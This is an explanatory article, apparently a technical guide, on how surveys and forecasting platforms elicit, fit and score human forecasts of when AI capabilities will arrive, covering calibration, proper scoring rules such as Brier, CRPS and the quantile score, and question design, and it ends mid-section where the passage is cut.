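# Eliciting and Scoring Human Forecasts of When AI Capabilities Will Arrive

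## What a date forecast is and when it counts as calibrated

Most forecasts of AI progress are forecasts of dates. A *capability date* is the first date on which an AI system meets a stated, checkable criterion, such as solving 90% of the problems in a named mathematics test. A question's *resolution* is a ruling, by criteria fixed in advance, on whether and when that happened. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009, and forecasting websites and tournaments have since taken up similar questions. The tools for judging the answers are older, and many come from meteorology, where a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known score for such forecasts in 1950.

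### Why a single year is a poor forecast

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues combined the answers into one curve, which gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, the date people tend to quote. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the same curve reaches 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110.

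The median year alone, 2047, leaves out most of this. The 20% point is 16 years before the median and the 80% point is 63 years after it, so the uncertainty is mostly on the late side. An agency that needs several years to build a testing programme wants to know the chance of an early arrival, which a median does not give. A single year is also hard to score, because if the event comes in 2040, the forecast was seven years off, but how bad that error is depends on how sure the forecaster was. Adamczewski advises against reducing such a survey to its median year and suggests quoting two points on the distribution instead.

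### Three forecasters and one event

Suppose forecasters A, B and C each give three dates for the same capability, stated in years from today. The capability then arrives after exactly 3 years.

| Forecaster | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date | Probability by year 3 | Density at year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 39% | 0.124 per year |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 65% | 0.120 per year |
| C | 5 | 10 | 20 | 12% | 0.065 per year |

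The *cumulative distribution function*, or CDF, gives the probability that the event has happened by each date. A's CDF is 25% at year 2 and 39% at year 3. A *quantile* is the date at which the CDF reaches a given probability, so A's 25% quantile is 2 years. The 50% quantile is the *median*, which for A is 4 years. The 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles are the *quartiles*. The *density* is the slope of the CDF, or the probability per unit of time around a date. A's density at year 3 is 0.124 per year, or about a 1% chance for any one month around then.

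Three quantiles do not settle the whole curve, so the example needs an assumption about its shape. Each forecaster's distribution is *log-normal*, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the normal bell curve. In all three cases the outer quartiles lie a factor of 2 either side of the median, and this fixes the rest:

F(t) = Φ( ln(t/m) / σ ), with σ = ln 2 / 0.6745 ≈ 1.03

Here m is the forecaster's median, Φ is the standard normal CDF, and 0.6745 is the standard normal's 75% quantile. For A at year 3, ln(3/4) / 1.03 is about −0.28, and Φ(−0.28) is 0.39.

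A log-normal distribution puts no probability on the past and has a long tail of late dates. The tail also makes a single-year answer ambiguous. A's distribution peaks at about 1.4 years, with a median of 4 years and a mean of 6.8 years. If asked only "when?", A could honestly give any of the three.

### The chance that it never happens

The three curves all climb towards 100%, so A, B and C are each certain that the capability will arrive eventually. Real forecasters often have doubts, and their CDFs level off below 100%. The remaining gap is the probability that the capability never arrives or, in practice, that it does not arrive before the last date the question covers.

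This gap changes the other numbers more than one might expect. Suppose A gives a 20% chance of never and keeps quartiles of 2, 4 and 8 years if the capability does arrive. The CDF is then a fifth lower at every date. A's overall median rises from 4 years to about 5½, the 75% quantile rises from 8 years to about 19, and there is no 90% quantile.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows the same effect in survey data from spring 2026. A panel of experts gave the probability that, before 2100, a majority of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI meant, roughly, a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a tolerable cost. The median expert put this probability at 80%. The median expert's date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, but these dates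 assume that the event happens this century. Multiplying the probabilities for those dates by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the calculation multiplies medians taken across different people's answers.

### Checking calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For yes/no questions, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance should occur. For dates, the check uses quantiles instead. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, explain a 25% quantile as a value that the forecaster expects the outcome to fall below in a quarter of cases. Across many questions, then, about a quarter of the events should arrive before the stated 25% date, half before the median and three quarters before the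 75% date.

If a forecaster answers 40 questions, 10 of the events should happen before their 25% dates. If 20 do, the forecaster's dates are too late. If 18 happen before the 25% date and 16 after the 75% date, only 6 fall between the two dates, where 20 should. That forecaster is overconfident, because the distributions are centered in about the right place but are far too narrow.

These counts vary by chance. With 40 independent questions, the standard deviation of the first count is 2.7, so anything from 5 to 15 is consistent with good calibration. With 8 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 10% chance of seeing no event at all before the 25% date. A single question can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. C's 25% date was year 5 and the event came in year 3, but an event should come before C's 25% date one time in four.

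The choice of questions to count also affects the result. Counting only the capabilities that have already arrived overrepresents early arrivals. To avoid this, the 25% check should count every question whose 25% date has passed, whether or not the event has happened, and leave out the rest, even those where the event has already happened.

### A calibrated forecast can be useless

If a quarter of all capabilities in a field arrive within 2 years of the question, half within 4 and three quarters within 8, then a forecaster who gives 2, 4 and 8 years as the quartiles for every capability is perfectly calibrated. But nobody can learn from those forecasts whether machine translation will come before robot surgery.

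A forecaster can even pass this calibration test on purpose with nonsense forecasts. If they state a 25% date a thousand years away on one question in four, and tomorrow on the other three, close to a quarter of the events will arrive before their stated 25% dates.

The 2/4/8 forecaster lacks *sharpness*, which is how narrow the distribution is, regardless of the outcome. A simple measure of sharpness is the distance between the outer quartiles, which is 3 years for B, 6 for A and 15 for C. Sharpness has no value by itself, since anyone can give a narrow range that turns out to be wrong. A useful forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, and a good score has to reward both together.

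### Scores that make honesty the best policy

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. The *Brier score* is strictly proper. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

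The proof takes two lines. Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and q the one the forecaster reports. With probability p the event happens and the loss is (1 − q)²; otherwise the loss is q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a loss of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a loss of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 90% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

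The Brier score can also distinguish between forecasters who are equally well calibrated. Suppose 10 of 20 events happen. One forecaster says 50% every time. Another says 90% for ten events, nine of which happen, and 10% for the other ten, one of which happens. Both are calibrated, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.25 and the second has 0.09.

The linear score, 1 − |outcome − q|, where higher is better, can reward dishonest forecasts, even though it looks just as sensible. Its expected value is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q. This is a straight line in q, so the best report is 100% when p is above one half and 0% when p is below one half. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of an online forecasting platform, illustrates the fault with a die. Someone who knows that the chance of a six is 1 in 6 does better on average by reporting 5% (an expected score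 of 0.80) than by reporting the truth (0.72).

If a tournament applied the linear score to A's CDF at every date, A would do best by reporting 0% before year 4 and 100% after it, which would reduce A's distribution to a single year.

A Brier score at one chosen date is proper, but it uses only the forecast probability of arrival by that date. If the question is whether the capability arrives by year 3, which it does, B scores best with 0.12, followed by A with 0.37 and C with 0.77. If the question is whether it arrives by year 2, which it does not, the order reverses and C scores best. This is why scores for whole distributions cover many dates at once.

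### Where the forecasts come from

Much of the evidence on how well people predict when AI advances will happen comes from four collections of forecasts. One is AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. For each milestone, each respondent gave three years with a probability for each, and no payment depended on accuracy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, from October 2025, mentions another survey in 2024 whose results are still to come.

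The Forecasting Research Institute organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Subject experts and *superforecasters*, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. In September 2025, the institute published an assessment of how accurate the tournament's near-term forecasts were.

The same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, with a new survey roughly every month. In the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues collected answers from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most questions ask for a quantity on a fixed date, often as quartiles, and some later ones ask for a year. The calibration check works the same way for both. LEAP awards prizes for accuracy using proper scoring rules.

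Metaculus (2026) describes itself as a forecasting platform and public benefit corporation. Its users forecast on a wide range of questions, and it scores them with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) they gave to the actual outcome. Its Community Prediction is a time-weighted median of their forecasts.

### What makes AI dates hard

A weather forecaster can collect hundreds of outcomes in a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are no such outcomes for AGI. The RAND report, which language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites an analysis of 95 older AI predictions in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed.

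We will also have to wait decades to check the calibration of forecasts with a median of 2050. LEAP mixes near and distant questions so that accuracy on the near ones can help show whom to believe on the distant ones. This is reasonable, but nobody has yet been able to test whether accuracy on near questions carries over to forecasts of AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short, precise questions and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones.

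Even careful people have trouble with the criteria that define a capability. AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform humans at all tasks and, separately, when they could take over all occupations. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ. Murphy and colleagues threw out a question on AI in school lessons because panelists had read it in opposite ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey on AGI sets the bar at the 90th percentile of professionals in its main text but at the top human performance in a footnote. Tying a question to a benchmark prevents some disputes over criteria, but a system may have seen the test items in training and pass without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

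The outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated. One better training method can bring forward advances in coding, mathematics and AI research in the same year, and a forecaster who didn't foresee it will predict dates that are too late for all three. Twenty such questions therefore provide much less evidence about calibration than twenty independent ones, and the margins of error worked out above are too narrow for them. Metaculus partly accounts for this in its tournaments by changing the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others.

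## Asking the question and turning the answers into a distribution

A respondent to a survey on AI dates usually gives three numbers. Before those numbers become a curve, the organisers have to choose the event, the form of the answer, a way of handling "never" and a family of curves. The wording of the event and the form of the answer can each move the median by decades. The choice of curve mostly affects the tails.

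### Feasible, demonstrated or announced

AI Impacts asks when a task will be "feasible", which Grace and colleagues define as the point when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for the task in under a year if it chose to. They tell respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. Feasibility in this sense is close to what people want to know about a technology, but nobody can observe it. If a lab could automate a surgeon's work but decides not to, it leaves no record of when it could have, so there is often no date to score the forecast against.

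Public events are easier to check than capabilities, but they come later. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* requires a system to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a lab can delay the date by keeping its system secret, even though the capability already exists. In its AGI question from spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also required that the system be on sale and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. If a lab is able to build a system in 2030, announces it in 2031 and first sells it within that price limit in 2034, each year is the correct answer to a different question.

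Even a question about a benchmark score needs rules for which results count. One forecasting survey asked for the best score by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the organisers accept only scores from a single attempt at each problem. They therefore excluded a reported 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 model, which they describe as the best of five attempts. The top score they accepted at the time was 70%, so this rule would change the answer to a question about when a score first exceeded 70%.

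### Who makes the ruling

Murphy and colleagues prefer to resolve LEAP's questions with published data or commissioned research. Where no data exist, they plan to ask the panel on the resolution date for its best estimate of the true value. *Long list of AI questions* words many of its questions so that a "resolution council" can make a judgment call. A council or a panel makes vaguer questions usable, but forecasters must then predict what its members will think as well as what AI will do.

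This can also confuse the people who write up the results. LEAP asked experts what share of panelists would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best described the state of AI, and the average answer was 23%. The report by Murphy and colleagues at first called this a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of panelists will pick the rapid scenario would also answer 23%, even though they see almost no chance that a majority will pick it. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute changed the wording after critics pointed this out.

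### When the test disappears

The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges conversed with programs and people and tried to tell them apart. In September 2021, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened on Metaculus. Five people took part, and their combined median was July 2031. The organisers had last held the contest in 2019, and the question was resolved as "Ambiguous", so nobody could be scored on it.

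The Metaculus question on weakly general AI has a version of the same problem. One of its four criteria is a Turing test equivalent to the Loebner silver prize, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an adversary. The prize no longer exists, but the question can still be resolved because it allows an equivalent test. Someone has to decide what counts as equivalent.

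It is better to decide when writing the question what will happen if developers stop reporting results on the test. The organisers can keep a copy of the test and run it themselves, or they can name a successor test and a matching threshold. They can also void the question, but this skews which questions get scored. Developers have little reason to keep reporting results on a test that their systems nearly pass, so the voided questions will probably include many where the capability was close.

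The best result on a benchmark can also change while a survey is open. METR, an AI evaluation group, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. LEAP's spring 2026 survey ran from April 20 to May 11 and asked for the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The starting level was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who answered after that date had a large advantage, so survey organisers should record the date of each answer and count "years from now" from that date.

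### Years for probabilities, or probabilities for years

Surveys commonly ask for points on a CDF in one of two ways. With *fixed probabilities*, the respondent gives the years by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. With *fixed years*, the respondent gives the probability that it will have happened within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a definite CDF in mind would give points on the same curve either way.

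Respondents tend to forecast earlier arrival when asked for the year by which an event reaches a given probability (fixed probabilities) than when asked for its probability by a given year (fixed years). In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of the two formats. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance within 17 years, while the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance within 34. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap in a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, where fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter.

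The effect is already there in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve. Adamczewski tabulates them for the 2023 survey, and these are the medians:

| Event | Years given for 10%, 50% and 90% | Probabilities given for fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% by year 10, 30% by year 20, 50% by year 40 |
| All occupations | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% by year 10, 2% by year 20, 10% by year 50 |

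For all tasks, the median respondent gives even odds at year 20 in one format and 30% in the other. (The task question stops at year 40 rather than 50 because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which the organisers kept so that results would stay comparable.)

We don't know which format is more accurate. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature and averaged the two. The 2023 survey also gave them equal weight. This is a reasonable compromise, but nobody has shown that the right answer is halfway between the two.

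A laboratory experiment in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2019) gives one possible reason for the gap. Some participants gave probabilities for preset intervals. Others gave several point estimates of the same quantity, with different penalties for guessing too high and too low. If a low guess is penalized three times as heavily per unit of error as a high one, the best answer is one's 75% quantile, so participants can report that quantile without stating a probability. The preset intervals led to distributions that were too narrow, while the point estimates showed no sign of this. But people who knew little about the subject did better with the intervals, apparently because the boundaries hinted at plausible values.

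The 10-, 20- and 50-year horizons in a survey may act as hints in the same way. If so, the fixed-years format pulls answers towards the dates the organisers picked, which helps only if those dates are sensible. Unlike the experiment, though, surveys about AI in 2050 have no known outcomes to compare the answers with.

### All tasks, or all occupations

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. In 2023, the median forecast was 2047 for all tasks, 24 years away, and 2116 for all occupations, 93 years away. Researchers gave 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations in 2016, and the dates 2060 and 2164 in 2022. The gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too.

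Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Only the task question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents estimate dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may lead them to expect full automation later. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation", or estimate when automation will be adopted rather than when it will be feasible, despite the instruction not to. A follow-up survey could test each explanation by changing one feature at a time.

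Adamczewski treats the two questions as two wordings of the same question and pools the answers with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One reason to pool them is that readers otherwise pick one result. Six of the seven papers he found that cited either 2023 result gave only the task figure. The drawback is that no respondent answered the pooled question, and 2073 is far from either group's answer.

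People quoting surveys also sometimes attach one survey's definition to another's results. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016) asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than doing every task. Sarma and colleagues attach this older definition to the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey, whose respondents never saw it. Anyone comparing surveys should check the wording in the original questionnaires.

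### Quartiles, charts and answers out of order

LEAP asks for quartiles, which is a fixed-probabilities format. There is some evidence that asking for quantiles identifies good forecasters better than asking people to divide 100% among preset ranges. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as exchange rates in a series of surveys. People's accuracy in the first survey correlated 0.58 with their accuracy in the last when they gave quantiles, but only 0.26 when they assigned probabilities to preset ranges.

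That is not the same as being more accurate. The experiment also scored each format differently, and in the researchers' simulations the score for probabilities separated good and bad forecasters poorly when the outcome fell where most people expected it. Some of the difference may therefore come from the scoring.

In the same experiment, some people entered quantiles in an impossible order, with the 5% value at the top and the 95% value at the bottom, or entered numbers that rose and then fell like a bell curve. People make similar mistakes when giving probabilities for fixed years. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 196 of 2,778 participants gave probabilities that went down over time, such as 30% within 10 years and 20% within 20. Seven of them gave answers that added up to 100%, presumably because they read the three dates as separate periods and divided the probability among them. Zhang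 and colleagues excluded 12 people whose answers did not rise.

It is better to catch such errors while people are still filling in the form. The usual remedy, deleting the answers afterward, excludes people who may have had sensible beliefs but misread the form. LEAP's software shows background information and past data, lets people drag their values on a chart or type them into boxes, and rejects quantiles that are out of order. A few people got around the check by editing their answers later. Corrections and exclusions together affected under 1% of forecasts.

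The checks can also use facts about the question. The record score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was 19% at the time, and Murphy and colleagues raised any forecast of the best score that fell below it, since a record can't go down. An equivalent check for a date question would rule out dates that have already passed. AI Impacts also had to convert answers such as "2033" into "10 years", which a clearer label on the answer box might have prevented.

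Forecasters can also draw the whole curve, so that nobody has to guess its shape from three numbers and they can see what it implies. Adamczewski points out that respondents to the AI Impacts surveys never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to their numbers. But drawing a full curve requires more detail than most people have thought about. In the Loebner Prize question, the combined forecast gave a 10.4% chance to dates before October 20, 2021, less than four weeks after the question opened. The contest had not been held for two years, so it's hard to believe that anyone meant this. Showing people a curve fitted to their three answers and letting them adjust it may be the best compromise.

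### Asking about "never"

A form that accepts only years cannot record doubts about whether the capability will ever arrive. Müller and Bostrom put a box marked "never" next to each of their three probabilities. Of 170 respondents, 2 ticked it for 10%, 7 for 50% and 28 for 90%. If a respondent ticked it for 90%, their CDF never reaches 90%, so they see more than a 10% chance that the capability will never arrive.

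The survey's published averages leave out people who answered "never", which makes the dates too early. Among the 142 people who named a year, the median date for a 90% chance was 2075. Placing the 28 "never" answers after every named year puts the median of all 170 answers at about the 60th percentile of the 142 named years. Anyone with the raw data can calculate that date without choosing a year to stand for "never".

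Answers of "never" can't be meaningfully averaged. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. A handful of these answers is enough to explain why the mean time until a 90% chance of machines doing all tasks was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities rather than years, so their final curves were not sensitive to the number chosen.

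The fixed-years format leaves "never" implicit. If someone gives 60% by year 50, the other 40% covers both later dates and no date. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI also leaves "never" implicit, but with a longer horizon. One snapshot of the forecast had a median of November 2027 and left 1.8% for dates after 2200.

The alternative is to ask separately whether the capability will ever arrive, as LEAP did for AGI in 2026. The median answers were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it happens, quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the arrival year.

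Suppose one forecaster gave exactly these answers. Let s be the probability that the event happens before 2100, and G(t) the CDF of the date if it does. The overall CDF up to 2100 is then

F(t) = s × G(t), with s = 0.8.

The overall median is the date at which F(t) = 0.5, which requires G(t) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. This is halfway between 50% and 75%, so linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives 2057 or 2058. A curve that is smooth in the logarithm of time gives 2056. The 25% date moves less, from 2039 to about 2042. The 75% date requires G(t) = 0.9375, which could be almost anywhere between 2065 and 2100, because the forecaster gave no information about that part of the curve.

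The conditional median is easy to misquote. The Forecasting Research Institute's own heading for this result gives 2050 as the median forecast and leaves out the condition. An organiser who asks the question in two parts should combine each person's answers before summarising the group, and publish the resulting figure.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

Analysts turn each person's answers into a full distribution so that they can read off probabilities at other dates or combine answers given in different formats. Forecaster A's quartiles of 2, 4 and 8 years give three points to fit.

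AI Impacts fits a *gamma distribution*, a family of curves for waiting times with two adjustable numbers. The shape k controls how the probability is spread between early and late dates, and the scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis. Its CDF is

F(t; k, θ) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. A computer then searches for the k and θ that minimize the squared errors in probability:

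[0.25 − F(2)]² + [0.50 − F(4)]² + [0.75 − F(8)]².

For A, the best-fitting shape is about 1.2 and the best-fitting scale is about 4.7 years. The curve passes through 26%, 48% and 76% instead of 25%, 50% and 75%.

LEAP measures the errors along the other axis, in units of the answer, which for a date question means years. Murphy and colleagues choose the curve whose quartiles are closest to the stated ones. For A, this gives a gamma distribution whose quartiles are all within about two months of 2, 4 and 8 years. A 10% error counts for more at a late date, where it spans more years, so this method tends to fit the late dates best.

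When an answer has limits at both ends, LEAP uses a *beta distribution*, which puts no probability outside them. The AGI question above, for example, allows only dates before 2100. A log-normal fitted to 2039, 2050 and 2065 would put about 8% of the probability after that.

A log-normal suits A perfectly, but only because the example was built that way. It can match three quartiles exactly only if the median squared equals the product of the other two, as in 4² = 2 × 8. Here are the three fits to A's answers:

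| Curve | By year 2 | By year 4 | By year 8 | By month 6 | After year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's stated answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | not asked | not asked |
| Log-normal | 25% | 50% | 75% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Gamma, least squares on probabilities | 26% | 48% | 76% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Gamma, least squares on quantiles | 27% | 48% | 75% | 6.5% | 0.4% |

Like the log-normal, the gamma and beta distributions assign no probability to the event never happening. Zhang and colleagues think this partly explains why their combined gamma curve was so steep. If the forecaster has separately given a probability that the event happens, one can fit the curve to the dates they gave on the condition that it does, then multiply the curve by that probability.

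### Three points and two parameters

A gamma distribution has two parameters, so its CDF can be fitted exactly to any two points but generally not to three. Adamczewski checked how much this affected the fits to the 2023 answers. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve passed exactly through two of the points but far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve gave 99.98% for that year.

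He blames the squared error. Least squares penalizes moving 90% to 99.98% and moving 50% to 60% about equally, because both are errors of about 10 percentage points. But the first cuts the chance that the event hasn't happened by then from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000, while the second is a mild change of opinion.

Adamczewski prefers *log loss*. With p for the respondent's probability and q for the curve's, it adds up

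−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

over the three points. Like squared error, it is smallest when q = p. Moving 90% to 99.98% raises the loss by 0.53, and moving 50% to 60% raises it by 0.02, so the first error now counts about 26 times as much. (Here log loss measures how well a curve matches a person's answers. It has nothing to do with whether the person turned out to be right.) With log loss, the fits stopped ignoring one of the points, though a gamma still could not match all three.

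Adamczewski's other remedy is a flexible curve that passes smoothly through every point. His version is proprietary and runs on a paid service, although the curves he fitted to the survey are public. A rough version can be made with just a spreadsheet, by converting each probability to the matching value of the standard normal distribution, plotting it against the logarithm of the date, and joining the points with straight lines. For A, the points already lie on one line, so the result is the log-normal.

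The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski tried both loss functions, several families of curves and his flexible ones, but it changed considerably when he switched from the mean to the median across respondents. He isn't sure why the fits mattered so little, but suggests that most were good enough. Even if 15% of the curves were 10 points too high at some date, the average would be only 1.5 points too high, and the bad fits are not all wrong at the same date or in the same direction.

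The fit matters much more for scoring individuals. If the capability had not arrived by year 150, the respondent who gave that outcome a 10% chance would be scored as if they had given it 0.02%. Anyone who pays forecasters by their scores should score the numbers the forecasters gave, or a curve they have seen and approved.

### Tails outside the elicited range

The three curves for A agree to within two percentage points at every date A was asked about. They disagree outside the range of those dates, where A gave no forecast. The log-normal gives a 2.2% chance of arrival within six months, while the gammas give about 6%. The log-normal also gives a 2.5% chance of arrival after year 30, six to nine times as much as the gammas.

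The part of a distribution outside the dates covered by the answers is guesswork, and its size depends on the question format. Asking for quartiles leaves half of the probability outside the stated dates, and Murphy and colleagues warn that their fitted curves may be less reliable there. Asking for the 10%, 50% and 90% points leaves a fifth outside. When the question fixes the years, the share depends on the answers. For the automation of all occupations, the median respondent gave 10% by year 50, the last date on the form, so the other 90% falls outside the period the question covered.

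The 2116 median for occupations therefore rests partly on extrapolation, since half of the respondents were only asked about years up to 2073. Further out, the curve is almost entirely extrapolated. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, it reaches 80% in 2843.

More flexible curves do not help here, because they also have to extrapolate past the last point. The only real remedy is to ask forecasters for more points in the range that matters to the decision. If an agency needs to know the chance that a capability arrives within a year, it should ask for that probability on the form.

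## Choosing a scoring rule for dates

Forecasters can answer a date question with probabilities for fixed dates, quantiles or a whole curve, and each format suits different scoring rules. Even among proper rules, the choice of rule can change which forecaster scores best. In the three-forecaster example, B scores best under some proper rules and A under others. Lower scores are better unless stated otherwise.

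### Brier scores on a ladder of dates

When forecasters give probabilities for a ladder of fixed dates, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10 years from now, organisers can add up the Brier scores at those dates:

Σ [F(tᵢ) − 1{x ≤ tᵢ}]²

F(tᵢ) is the stated probability of arrival by date tᵢ, and x is the date the event happened. The term 1{x ≤ tᵢ} is 1 if the event had happened by tᵢ and 0 otherwise. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the manual for the scoringrules software library, calls this sum the ranked probability score. Each reported probability affects only its own term, and each term is smallest on average when the forecaster reports the probability they believe, so the sum is proper. The curve between the dates does not affect the score.

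The choice of dates can decide the winner. With a date at the end of each of the next ten years, B wins with a total of 0.58, against 1.21 for A and 3.77 for C. With only years 1, 2, 5 and 10, A wins with 0.28, against 0.35 for B and 0.82 for C. Eight of the ten yearly dates fall in year 3 or later, when B's high probabilities are right. In the shorter set, half the dates come before the event, and B had put the chance of the event happening by year 2 at 50%.

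A ladder with a single date can miss a forecaster's worst errors. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had language models forecast quantities such as a player's treasury in simulated strategy games. More capable models had better Brier scores on yes/no questions (rank correlation 0.45). They did worse when scored on whole distributions at the longest horizon (−0.42), because they set their 90% quantiles far too high when growth later broke down. Brier scores computed from those same distributions at one threshold also reversed that ranking. This is a reason to include some very early and very late dates in the ladder.

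### The CRPS

Adding more and more dates to the ladder leads to the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ [F(t) − 1{x ≤ t}]² dt

Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score of the CDF added up over all dates. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the CRPS to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler.

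The reason it is proper carries over from the Brier score. If a forecaster believes F and reports G, the expected Brier loss at date t is [G(t) − F(t)]² + F(t)[1 − F(t)]. Integrating over dates gives

expected CRPS = ∫ [G(t) − F(t)]² dt + ∫ F(t)[1 − F(t)] dt.

Only the first integral depends on the report, and it is zero only when G matches F.

For dates in years, the CRPS is also in years. It is 1.21 for A, 0.72 for B and 5.18 for C. The CRPS of a single date named with certainty is its absolute error, so a forecaster who said "exactly year 4" would have scored 1.00 and beaten A. But that would have been luck, because if A's distribution is right, reporting it gives an expected CRPS of 3.6 years, while saying "exactly year 4" gives 4.7.

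Gneiting and Raftery note that the CRPS is strictly proper only for distributions with a finite mean. If a forecaster sees any chance that the event never happens, the expected loss is infinite whatever they report. Organisers can avoid this by ending the integral at a fixed last date, which also helps them score forecasts of events that have not happened yet.

### The quantile score

When the answers are quantiles, the organiser fixes the probability and the forecaster chooses the date. The Brier score works badly for such answers. Suppose an organiser asks for a 25% date and scores the answer as a 25% probability of arrival by that date. The loss is 0.5625 if the event has happened by then and 0.0625 if it has not, so the forecaster gets the best score by naming a date so early that the event can't have happened. Jose and Winkler make the general point in *Evaluating quantile assessments*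 (2009) that rules designed for probabilities give the wrong incentives for quantiles.

The quantile score, also called pinball loss or the S-score, solves this by penalising early and late dates differently. For a quantile at level α, a reported date r and an outcome x, the loss is

α(x − r) if the event comes after r, and (1 − α)(r − x) if it comes before.

At the 25% level, a date that is too late costs three times as much per year of error as a date that is too early. To see why honesty is best, suppose a forecaster considers moving r one day later. If the event happens before r, which has probability F(r), the move costs 1 − α of a day. Otherwise it saves α of a day. The expected change per day is

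(1 − α)F(r) − α[1 − F(r)] = F(r) − α.

Moving the reported date r later lowers the expected loss while F(r) is below α and raises it once F(r) is above α. The expected loss is therefore lowest where F(r) = α, which is the α quantile. A's honest 25% date is year 2. If A believes the log-normal curve, reporting year 2 gives an expected loss of 1.39 years, and reporting year 4 gives 1.66.

These are the scores for the event in year 3:

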